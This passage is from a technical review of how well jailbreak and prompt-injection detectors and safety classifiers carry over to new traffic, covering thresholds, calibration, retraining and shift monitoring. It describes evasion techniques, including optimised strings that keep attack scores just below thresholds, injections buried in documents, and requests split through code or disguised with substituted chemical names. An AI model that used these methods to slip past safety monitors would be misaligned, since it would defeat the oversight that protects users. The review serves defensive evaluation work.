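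Tehabsim and colleagues did not fit a calibration map, but we can use their error rates to estimate how a change in prompts would affect one. If 1% of prompts were attacks, about 16% of the prompts flagged by the Dolly threshold on Llama-2 would be attacks at the intended 5% false-positive rate, but only 4.6% would be at the 19.8% rate on ToxicChat. An operator who kept the 16% estimate would overstate the risk of a flagged prompt more than threefold, even if they knew the true share of attacks.

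In one case, HiddenDetect on Mistral, the shift went the other way. With the Dolly threshold, it flagged only 2.6% of ToxicChat prompts and caught 3.7% of attacks. The new threshold was lower and caught 9.4% of attacks.

### How an AUROC of 0.942 can go with 11% detection

Results differ widely between attack families, which the averages don't show. One family, SAA, adds a fixed template and an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK separated SAA prompts from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.942, but with its threshold set on ToxicChat, it caught only 11.4% of the SAA prompts.

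The two figures are compatible because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while an operator uses one. The SAA prompts had very similar scores, most of them just below the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues report that detection rises from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate goes from 5.4% to 7.6%. At the original threshold, 27 of 500 harmless prompts and 57 of 500 SAA prompts were flagged. Lowering the threshold enough to flag 11 more harmless prompts would have caught all 500 SAA prompts.

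These counts put the AUROC on these prompts between about 0.93 and 0.95, however few attacks the operator catches. Every SAA prompt scored higher than at least 92.4% of the harmless prompts, and the SAA prompts below the threshold scored higher than at most 94.6%.

The 11.4% figure is fragile for the same reason, since a slightly different calibration sample could have moved the threshold below most of the attacks' scores. The failure on Llama-3 was more stable, with an AUROC of 0.918 and a detection rate of 0.2%. The pattern was not limited to SAA. MTK on Llama-2 detected 3.4% of harmful requests translated into Zulu (AUROC 0.902), but 96.3% of jailbreaks that real users had shared (AUROC 0.981).

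The 500 SAA prompts all contained the same harmful request, which may explain why their scores were so close together. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a set of 850 different requests in the SAA format. MTK still caught only 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Removing the optimised strings raised detection to 93.5% and 96.9%, so on these two models the string, not the request, kept the score below the threshold.

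A new threshold can help with these cases, but it causes more false alarms. In other cases the scores ranked prompts poorly. The linear probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.586 for SAA. HiddenDetect's was 0.090, which means it usually scored SAA prompts lower than harmless ones. Windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, because the optimised strings are very improbable text, but its average AUROC across all twelve families was at most 0.60.

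Stricter thresholds widen the gap between how well a detector ranks prompts and how many attacks it catches. At a false-positive target of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but caught 17.4%.

### Changing the reference prompts

MTK's score for a prompt also depends on a set of reference prompts, so replacing the reference prompts updates the scorer even if the code and the response model stay the same.

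Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious references with prompts in the SAA format. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with more prompts of the kind already there. They set a new threshold each time, again for 5% false positives, and averaged the results over three sets of references. Each cell in the table gives detection of SAA, then average detection of the other eleven families.

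| References | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% / 61% | 0.2% / 79% | 44% / 47% | 1% / 56% |
| Control | 0% / 56% | 0.2% / 79% | 36% / 42% | 1% / 56% |
| SAA format | 71% / 56% | 100% / 73% | 32% / 10% | 100% / 49% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new references raised SAA detection from almost zero to 100%, while detection of the other families fell by six or seven percentage points. On Mistral, every result got worse, and detection of the other families fell from 47% to 10%. The drop to 56% on Llama-2 matches the control, so the SAA references probably did not cause it.

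An operator who responded to a new attack by adding examples of it to the detector's data, and then tested only that attack, would see a large improvement on three of the four models and miss the losses elsewhere. Detection can also change by chance. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew the references at random and kept the test prompts fixed, SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%.

The published MTK results may partly reflect favorable random seeds. The release specifies a seed for each response model, which determines the references and the sampled attacks. Compared with 50 other seeds, the specified one gave the best average AUROC on three response models and the second best on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why MTK's developers chose those seeds.

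### Injection detectors on new kinds of attack

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, applied the same design to three released injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold for 1% false positives on the 399 harmless prompts in deepset, a public dataset whose injections are written as standalone prompts, then froze it for four other sets. Each table cell gives the false-negative rate first and the false-positive rate second.

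| Test set | Attacks / harmless | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 86M | Prompt-Guard-2 22M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (source) | 263 / 399 | 55% / 1% | 53% / 1% | 84% / 1% |
| Harmful text inserted in documents | 60 / 778 | 65% / 40% | 22% / 15% | 90% / 3% |
| Instructions in documents that hijack the task | 150 / 778 | 69% / 40% | 69% / 15% | 97% / 3% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 396 / 398 | 14% / 1% | 1% / 17% | 8% / 20% |
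| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | 0 / 339 | – / 46% | – / 19% | – / 13% |

The false-negative rate ranges from 1% to 97%, but the threshold's failure to carry over to new prompts doesn't explain all of that spread. The detectors already missed more than half of the attacks in the source data, where the threshold was meant to work. They missed a far smaller share of jailbreaks, probably because jailbreaks resemble what their developers trained them to catch.

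The false-positive rate is the clearer failure, since the thresholds were set to control it. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of harmless documents against a target of 1%. For the 86M detector, misses on harmful text in documents fell from 53% to 22%, but the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15%, so at least part of the improvement may come from higher scores on documents of all kinds.

The samples are small. Only four harmless source prompts scored above each threshold, so by chance alone the true false-positive rate on similar prompts could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%. The 22% miss rate comes from 13 misses among 60 attacks, with a 95% interval of 12% to 33%. All the documents come from one benchmark, and half the inputs contain 19 tokens or fewer, which is much shorter than most real emails. The miss rates also depend on what counts as an attack. After early tests, Biswas removed some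 kinds of instruction from the attack set, such as requests to recommend a book, because a detector is arguably right to pass those.

### Setting new thresholds on the target documents

Biswas also set new thresholds on the harmless documents, as an operator could do after noticing the false alarms. This restored the 1% false-positive rate, but ProtectAI-v2 missed 98% of the harmful insertions and 99% of the hijacks. Its AUROC on both was below 0.5, so attacks tended to score lower than harmless documents. The 86M Prompt-Guard-2 missed 68% of the insertions and 96% of the hijacks.

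A controlled test suggests that this happens because harmless text around an instruction lowers its score. Biswas gave ProtectAI-v2 harmlessly worded hijack instructions, which scored 0.52 on average as standalone prompts and 0.07 when placed inside documents.

Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model that Biswas prompted as a judge, failed differently. It had an AUROC of 0.909 on hijacks but missed 80.5% of them at the frozen threshold. It flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, well below the intended 1%, so the threshold was too strict for this target. Biswas calls this purely a calibration failure, which may be too optimistic because the paper does not report results for this judge with a threshold reset on the documents. MTK's results on SAA show that detection can be very low at a small false-positive rate even when the AUROC is above 0.9.

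### How certain the detectors were about the attacks they missed

If a detector scores a missed attack at 0.45, the score indicates uncertainty, and an operator could send such cases to a human. Biswas's severity metric is the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's probability that the prompt is an attack. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every test set with enough misses to measure it, so the average p for missed attacks was about 0.01 or lower.

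The high severity mostly follows from the thresholds, as Biswas acknowledges. A missed attack has to score below the threshold t, so its severity is at least 1 − t. Thresholds of 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021 put the minimum severity at 0.972, 0.996 and 0.979, so severity staying near 1 across the test sets is weak evidence that anything carried over. Biswas has better evidence in the average scores of missed attacks, which were about 0.001 to 0.007. These were between two and thirty times lower than the threshold, so sending uncertain cases to a human would not have caught the attacks.

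Whether such low scores are miscalibrated depends on how common attacks are. On the source data, the 86M Prompt-Guard-2 passed 395 harmless prompts and 140 attacks, all with scores below 0.004. So 26% of the prompts it passed were attacks, whereas the scores, read as probabilities, implied less than 0.4%. But attacks made up 40% of that sample. If they made up only 1% and the error rates stayed the same, 0.5% of the passed prompts would be attacks, which is close to what the scores implied. The detector would still miss 53% of the attacks.

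### Why pooled calibration error hides missed attacks

Biswas calculated expected calibration error (ECE) on attacks and harmless items together (pooled ECE) and on attacks alone, with the correct probability for each attack set to 1 (attack-only ECE). For the 86M Prompt-Guard-2 on harmful text in documents, pooled ECE was 0.062, which suggests good calibration, but attack-only ECE was 0.907.

The pooled ECE is much lower than the attack-only ECE mostly because the set contained 778 harmless documents and only 60 attacks. An attack-only ECE of 0.907 means that the attacks had an average score of 0.093. If the harmless documents added no error, the pooled ECE would be 0.907 × 60 / 838 = 0.065, close to the reported figure. A detector that gave every item a score of 0 would miss every attack and still have a pooled ECE of 0.072.

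Biswas proves that this dilution has no limit. The argument is short. Let y be 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless item, and let N be the number of items. Multiplying each bin's gap by its share of the items gives

pooled ECE = (1/N) × Σ over bins | Σ over items in the bin (y − p) |.

Suppose the detector gives m attacks scores of at most ε. Each attack adds a number between 0 and 1 to the sum for its bin, so together they can change the pooled ECE by at most m/N. If we add harmless items and keep the same m attacks, N grows and m/N falls towards zero. The average of 1 − p over those attacks is still at least 1 − ε, because it doesn't include harmless items. Pooled ECE can therefore be close to zero even when the detector gives every attack a score near zero.

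Sixty missed attacks can add at most 0.072 to the pooled ECE when there are 838 items, and at most 0.001 when there are 60,000. Attacks are rare in live traffic, so a low pooled ECE there gives almost no information about how many get through.

Attack-only ECE is also flawed, because a perfectly calibrated scorer can do badly on it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the calibrated probabilities for those 100 are 0.01 for 6 responses, 0.07 for 14, 0.20 for 20 and 0.60 for 60. The average probability among the harmful responses is 0.41, so the attack-only ECE is 0.59, although every probability is correct. The metric depends on both calibration and the scorer's ability to separate harmful from harmless responses, so only a perfect scorer would get zero.

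The 0.907 is best read as a measure of how low the attacks scored. The false-negative rate is more directly useful to an operator with a fixed threshold. An operator who uses the probabilities themselves also needs the calibration map at low scores, and enough labelled attacks in that range to estimate it.

### Holding out whole datasets

Frozen-threshold experiments test a finished detector, while leave-one-dataset-out tests measure how much a detector's accuracy depends on having similar data in its training set. Researchers train the detector on every dataset except one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for each dataset.

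*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports this kind of experiment with 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, including jailbreaks, injections, plain harmful requests and harmless text. The detectors were linear probes on the activations of four language models. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets in training and testing, and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across the four models, AUROC dropped by 0.080 to 0.165.

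The gap probably arises because a probe can detect which dataset a prompt came from instead of whether it is an attack. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so identifying the dataset was often enough to get the label right. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Seven standard methods for improving generalisation changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, and none came close to removing the gap.

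At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the errors of the Llama-3.1-8B probe varied widely across held-out datasets. It flagged 0.4% of harmless Dolly prompts and 17.4% of harmless emails from Enron, the former energy company. An operator who tested only on Dolly would again expect far too few false alarms. On datasets with only malicious prompts, the probe caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent but 42.8% of the requests in HarmBench. With Qwen-3.5-2B as the response model, the probe caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

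Leaving out one dataset may still leave similar data in training. When Fomin held out all plain harmful requests together, instead of one dataset at a time, detection of them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, the same change lowered detection by about one point or less. Holding out a whole category is closer to what happens when attackers invent a new family of attacks, but even these tests use published attacks by people who weren't trying to get past this detector.

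Fomin also found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets. That range exaggerates the shift in scores, because the best threshold is the one with the highest F1, which depends on the share of attacks in the dataset. One of the two datasets with a best threshold of 0.01 is 95% malicious, and flagging everything in it would give an F1 of 98%. But the other is only 37% malicious, so the share of attacks can't explain the whole range. Fomin did not report ECE for the held-out datasets.

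### A vendor's more favourable result

In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) of Constellation Network report much better results for Gate, a commercial detector. Their preprint treats the detector as a black box, so readers can't inspect its design. They applied one threshold to 16 public benchmarks totaling 12,111 prompts. Gate caught 95.4% of the attacks, with 1.0% false positives. Its ECE was 0.8%, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.2%.

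The main test is easier than Fomin's because Gate trained on other prompts from the same 16 benchmarks. Goehausen and Sousa also describe choosing the threshold, subject to a limit of 1%, on the same predictions they then evaluated, so the 1.0% is not a test result. The rates on single benchmarks are more informative because they did not have to meet that limit. Gate flagged 1.4% of the harmless prompts in one set and 2.7% of those in NotInject, the set of harmless prompts with suspicious words that Biswas also used. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46% of NotInject at its frozen threshold.

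A single threshold can therefore work across varied prompts if the detector's training data covers them. Gate did worse on an unfamiliar format. When its developers left a role-play benchmark out of training, its F1 on that benchmark was well below its average on the other held-out benchmarks. They say they did not test attacks aimed at newer models or attackers who adapt to the detector.

### From missed prompts to successful attacks

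None of these error rates converts directly into a rate of harm. Biswas partly addressed this by running the 210 document injections on two Qwen2.5 models with no other defence. The injected instruction worked in 41% of cases on the 7-billion-parameter model and 43% on the 3-billion-parameter model. Attacks that the two larger detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught, so the misses were not mainly attacks that would have failed anyway.

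ProtectAI-v2 missed 68% of the 210 injections, and the 86M Prompt-Guard-2 missed 56%. But the share of injections that both got past the detector and worked on the larger model was 26% for one and 25% for the other. Ranking the detectors by miss rate would have suggested a difference in protection that did not appear in the outcomes.

An attack succeeds in this test if the model follows the injected instruction, which may be harmless in itself. The most reliable attack, with a 100% success rate, made the model replace words with emoji.

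Tehabsim and colleagues considered using automated judges to measure harm, but found that the judges' labels did not reliably identify harm that someone could act on. They read 40 responses that HarmBench's judge had marked as harmful, and only 3 met their stricter standard. Because the sample is small, the true share of marked responses that meet it could be from about 2% to 20%.

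## Records of detectors over months and in live service

Live traffic often changes gradually, as users find new things to ask and jailbreaks spread from person to person, whereas switching a detector from one prompt collection to another changes all its inputs at once. The evidence on gradual change comes from an academic dataset covering ten months of 2023 and from AI developers' reports on scorers that run on their own traffic.

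### Ten months of dated prompts

For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones, dated February to December 2023. They included only reusable jailbreaks, templates that work with many harmful requests.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted templates and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site and found 76 suitable templates. To simulate attackers, they drew ten templates for each day. On average, half were drawn in proportion to total votes, as a novice might choose, and the rest in proportion to how fast their votes were rising. The dates therefore come from a model of popularity, not from records of actual attacks.

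The other 900 come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from sites such as Reddit and Discord. Many of its 2,674 distinct "jailbreaks" were role-play stories that nobody could reuse with another request. Piet and colleagues removed 1,036 by keyword, read the remaining 1,638 and kept about 900 as templates. Most of these contained no harmful request, so the team added a different one to each.

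The benign prompts come from WildChat. To find jailbreaks hidden among them, Piet and colleagues had Mistral-7B answer each prompt and ran the answers through OpenAI's moderation scorer. They read the 1,200 prompts whose answers it flagged, and 54 were jailbreaks. Any jailbreak that Mistral refused would probably have stayed in the benign set. The labels record only whether a prompt contains a jailbreak, not whether the response was harmful.

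### How a fixed detector aged

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the first month of prompts and left it unchanged for the other nine. Its false-negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With about 390 jailbreaks a month, misses rose from roughly one a month to 21. The false-negative rate averaged 4.2% over the nine months, plus or minus two percentage points across ten training runs.

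This decline is small compared with the results of the frozen-threshold experiments, where Biswas found false-negative rates from 1% to 97% on different kinds of attack. Part of the reason may be how Piet and colleagues drew the templates. They based the draws on total votes, which accumulate, so old templates stay in circulation and the mix of attacks changes slowly.

Most of the results compare detectors at the same false-positive rate, which suggests that the team set each threshold using the test prompts, which an operator cannot do. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the whole dataset produces only about 20 false alarms, or two a month, so a few unusual benign prompts could noticeably change the measured false-negative rate.

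The study reports error rates, not calibration curves. Piet and colleagues also found that the lowest score given to any jailbreak each day fell gradually. This shows that the scores changed, but not what share of prompts at a given score were jailbreaks.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Human labels for every new prompt would be too expensive, so Piet and colleagues tested a loop in which the detector supplies its own:

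1. People label the first month of prompts, and the team trains the detector on them.
2. For the next week, the detector labels each new prompt as a jailbreak or benign.
3. The team adds that week's prompts to the training set and treats the detector's labels as correct.
4. The team retrains the detector on everything collected so far, uses the new version for the following week, and repeats from step 2.

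The loop can keep up with gradual change. If a new template shares most of its wording with an old one, the detector still flags it, but with a lower score. Retraining on that label raises the score for the new wording, which makes the next variant easier to catch.

Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels lowered the average false-negative rate from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining on human labels for every prompt gave the same 0.3%. In the last month of data, monthly retraining did as well as weekly.

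Other retraining intervals worked less well when people had labelled only the first week instead of the first month. The table gives false-negative rates for that case at two false-positive rates (FPR).

| Retraining | Own labels, 0.3% FPR | Human labels, 0.3% FPR | Own labels, 1% FPR | Human labels, 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Weekly | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
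| Monthly | 4.4% | 0.2% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% | 3.7% | 0.3% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector that never retrained did better than all three that retrained on their own labels. With human labels, the false-negative rate stayed at 0.4% or lower even when the detector retrained only every two months. The main problem was therefore wrong labels, which longer intervals between retraining made worse. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a percentage point or less may be noise.

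Piet and colleagues also tried to reduce computation by retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about. With a month of human labels to start from, this raised the false-negative rate from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly above the 2.0% without retraining. The detector's labels are probably wrong most often on those prompts.

The loop might also do worse where jailbreaks are rarer. About one prompt in six in the dataset is a jailbreak, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the detector mislabels only about 20 benign prompts as jailbreaks, compared with nearly 3,900 jailbreaks it labels correctly. If jailbreaks made up 0.1% of traffic and the error rates stayed the same, about half of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks would be benign. Piet and colleagues did not test the loop with jailbreaks that rare.

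### Attacks unlike those in training

Self-labelling can make a detector worse when a completely new kind of attack appears. If the detector labels the attack benign, the attack enters the training set as a benign example, which makes the next version less likely to flag it.

Piet and colleagues tested the detector on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were not in the dataset. It caught 12% of the 1,200 GCG prompts and 9% of the 1,600 AutoDAN prompts. They did not feed these attacks through the weekly loop, so the experiment doesn't show detection getting worse. If they had, about nine in ten of the loop's first labels for these prompts would have been wrong.

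Their second method, active monitoring, identifies a jailbreak by its effect instead of its wording. When a response looks harmful, the system extracts the suspected template from the prompt, combines it with ten other harmful requests and checks whether a model complies. This caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts. The method needs no new human labels, but it relies on OpenAI's moderation scorer to recognise harmful responses, so the scorer must also work on responses to new attacks.

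Active monitoring was less accurate on the dataset's own jailbreaks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 18.5% of all attempts and 4.1% of those that produced a harmful response. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the detector's training set.

The study covers only single-message jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to get around it. An attacker who could test prompts against the detector would have no reason to change methods slowly. Piet and colleagues also assume that a prompt's correct label never changes, which rules out concept shift.

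### Refusal rates on Claude's traffic

Anthropic has published refusal rates from live traffic for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. These scorers are trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and prohibited content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that guarded against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It resisted jailbreaks well but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version for the same harms refused about 1.74%. The team reset the thresholds but also expanded the training data and the rules on harmless content, so the figures don't show how much the new thresholds contributed.

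Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds for a narrower version, aimed at chemical weapons, that blocked the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives on public datasets below set limits. One limit was a rise of 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 points, below that limit.

This rise of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations amounts to 19 refusals. If the classifiers caused all of them, the 95% interval for the rise is about 0.23 to 0.59 points, so the effect is small but probably real. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* web page, however, describes the rise as not statistically significant.

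The average also hides differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions, so a research chemist could be refused more often than the average for all traffic suggests.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four later systems. They set the thresholds of the first three using WildChat.

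| System | Target refusal rate on WildChat | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Cascade, in which a cheap classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 0.1% for the stronger classifier alone | 0.036% |
| Production system, in which a probe passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | Not stated | 0.050% |

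The three systems with a stated target all refused less live traffic than intended. Tehabsim and colleagues saw the reverse when they moved thresholds from curated Dolly prompts to real users' prompts. The results probably differ because WildChat consists of real conversations, including a few jailbreaks. The cascade's screening stage also lowers its refusal rate, because the system can refuse only exchanges that both classifiers flag.

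The separate classifiers and the exchange classifier had the same target refusal rate on WildChat, but their live refusal rates differed almost twofold. They screened traffic for different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, so the difference may come from the classifiers, the responses or the users. Meeting the target on WildChat did not determine the live refusal rate, although every live rate was below the target.

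The production system's 0.05% refusal rate and the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported measure different things, although Cunningham and colleagues describe the first as much lower. The 0.38% is a rise in refused conversations after adding classifiers for chemical weapons only, while the 0.05% is the share of queries refused by a system that covers more kinds of weapon. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of queries, so the drop from 0.073% to 0.050% is a fairer measure of the improvement.

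The figures also cover short periods. Cunningham and colleagues ran the production system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025, and the other three rates come from the first week after each system's deployment. They don't report how any system's rate changed over the following months.

### What a low refusal rate leaves open

Cunningham and colleagues report no human labels of harm for the live exchanges that the classifiers refused or passed. The false-positive rate can't be much above the refusal rate, because false alarms are only part of the refusals. But the refusal rate is almost useless for estimating missed harm. Suppose that in every million exchanges, ten ask for help with a weapon and a system refuses 490 harmless ones. Its refusal rate is 0.050% if it catches all ten and 0.049% if it catches none.

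Anthropic instead looked for missed harm by paying outsiders to attack the systems. A language model graded the answers each attack obtained, and Cunningham and colleagues counted the attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and one in 198,000 queries to the production system.

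The production system's rate is about a quarter of the older system's, but it is based on a single vulnerability, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the older system's rate of 0.019. Anthropic also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards between the two campaigns. The result is encouraging but doesn't establish that the production system is harder to break.

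Further testing of the older design also revealed two new kinds of attack. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through computer code. Others had the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, so the output classifier could not recognise the answer as harmful without seeing the prompt. The exchange classifier was a response to these attacks, which nobody could have predicted from the older design's refusal rate of 0.073%.

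The software around a classifier can fail too. During tests of the prototype, Sharma and colleagues found that an error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response. A false-negative rate measured on the classifier alone would not reflect this error.

The production system's probe reads activations from the response model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selects which exchanges the classifier sees, about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's logits. An update to the response model could change the probe's scores, which could change both which exchanges reach the classifier and their final scores. Anthropic would then have to check the threshold again, even if the classifier stayed the same.

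Anthropic produced all of these live figures itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* was peer reviewed and appeared at ICLR 2026, but reviewers do not normally have access to a company's traffic. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government AI institutes and the non-profit FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system, but they don't report the results of those attacks separately. They also mention OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier identifies the topic before one that uses more computation checks the content.

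### Gemini probes on another product's traffic

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The benign training data included traffic from one Google product, and the data for setting and testing the thresholds included traffic from another. The researchers set the thresholds on short prompts only, weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and kept those thresholds fixed for the tests.

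The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a false-positive rate of 0.7% on short benign prompts, all of them about coding. They also tested very long prompts, which they made by adding code from public repositories to shorter requests. The benign ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows how the same thresholds worked on both lengths.

| Probe | Benign prompts flagged, short | Benign prompts flagged, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long |
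|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaging over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention, averaging with learned weights | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax with 20 parts, each taking its highest token score | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe, taking the highest average over a short window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

Averaging scores over a whole prompt dilutes a short harmful request. Fifty harmful tokens make up less than 0.006% of a 900,000-token prompt, so they barely change its average. Taking the maximum instead makes long harmless prompts more likely to score high, because every extra token is another chance for a high score. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, so a short harmful request still raises the score and an isolated high-scoring token has less effect.

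A threshold set on short prompts can therefore produce too many false alarms or too many misses on long ones, depending on how the probe combines its token scores. Operators can measure prompt length, so they could set a separate threshold for long prompts. Whether this would make the weaker probes usable depends on how well they rank long prompts, which can't be determined because Kramár and colleagues report error rates at only one threshold.

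Even the selected probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. It also flagged 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, so its 0.7% false-positive rate on coding prompts would not apply to a service for security professionals.

The cybersecurity prompts have more reliable labels than the ordinary traffic, because experts curated and labelled the short ones, while Kramár and colleagues treated the traffic samples as benign. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini. The paper's main text gives no flag rate or error rate from that service, so the 0.7% on saved prompts cannot be compared with a live figure.

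## Detecting and correcting a shift without new harm labels

An operator gets a score for every item in live traffic but harm labels for almost none. Operators cannot identify the cause of a shift from unlabelled scores, but they can use the scores as an early warning. Other methods also try to correct for a shift, by reweighting old labels or estimating the new harm rate.

### Comparing recent scores with a reference

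The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of scores without assuming a shape for either. The operator keeps a fixed reference sample and a sliding window of the most recent scores, say the last 100. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference scores at or below x, and F_win(x) the same share in the window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F_win(x) − F_ref(x)|.

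If 90% of the reference scores but only 70% of the scores in the window are at or below 0.1, D is at least 0.20. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold.

Rare changes are hard to detect by comparing score distributions. If new attacks replace 1% of traffic, they shift the true cumulative distribution by at most 0.01 at any score, however extreme their own scores are. Two samples of 100 from the same distribution often differ by much more than that, and the usual 5% significance threshold for a single comparison is a gap of about 0.19.

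The monitor also makes a new comparison whenever an item arrives, and each one could raise a false alarm. Ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would give a 40% chance of at least one. Comparisons on overlapping windows aren't independent, so the overall rate is usually easiest to find by simulation.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran 50 streams of harmless prompts through the monitor, recorded the highest D in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. The threshold is noisy because it depends almost entirely on the two highest. It also controls false alarms only over streams of similar length, not over months of use.

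### Betting against "no change"

A sequential betting test limits false alarms however long the monitor runs. The operator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on where each new score will rank among the reference scores. Let p be the share of reference scores below the new one. Each bet multiplies the operator's wealth by 1 + η(p − 0.5), where the stake η is between −2 and 2. If nothing has changed and the reference is accurate, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the bet is fair for any stake in that range. If scores rise so that every p is 0.7, a stake of 1 multiplies the wealth by 1.2 each time, and the wealth passes $20 after 17 items.

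For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/0.05 = $20. Fair bets keep the average wealth at $1 under any betting strategy, including one that stops betting at $20. If more than 5% of unchanged streams reached $20 under that strategy, the average would exceed $1, which is impossible. At most 5% of unchanged streams can therefore ever cause a false alarm, a result called Ville's inequality.

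The operator must choose each stake before seeing the score. An intermediate version of Leong's code set the stake using the current score and raised false alarms in 40% of simulated streams of fair coin tosses. The corrected version raised them in 0.7%. No published result relied on the faulty version.

An inaccurate reference sample can also make the bets unfair. If the reference scores are slightly low by chance, new scores might rank at 0.52 on average even though nothing has changed. A strategy that learns from past results would then win steadily until it caused a false alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses an earlier remedy, which subtracts an amount from the result of every bet to allow for possible error in the reference.

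*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) calculates the exact odds instead. A new score can rank in any of n + 1 positions among n reference scores. If N of the first t − 1 new scores fell in one position, the chance that the next falls there is (1 + N) / (n + t). Bets that are fair at these odds keep the false-alarm guarantee.

A small reference sample limits what any such test can detect. Kuang and Xia give an upper bound on the chance of detection when scores are normally distributed and their average shifts. With 100 reference scores, a 5% false-alarm limit and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the chance of detection is at most 26%, even if monitoring never stops. The bound applies to every test whose false-alarm rate is guaranteed for all possible distributions.

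A test that relies on one particular bet can miss some changes. When Kuang and Xia changed the spread of simulated scores but not their centre, a test that bet on higher or lower ranks almost never detected the change in 1,000 scores. A test that bet on extreme ranks against middle ones detected it almost every time.

### What Leong's alarms detected

Leong tested the KS monitor on Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller safety classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different collection. The 800 runs covered five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. The table shows the average number of items between the shift and the alarm.

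| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
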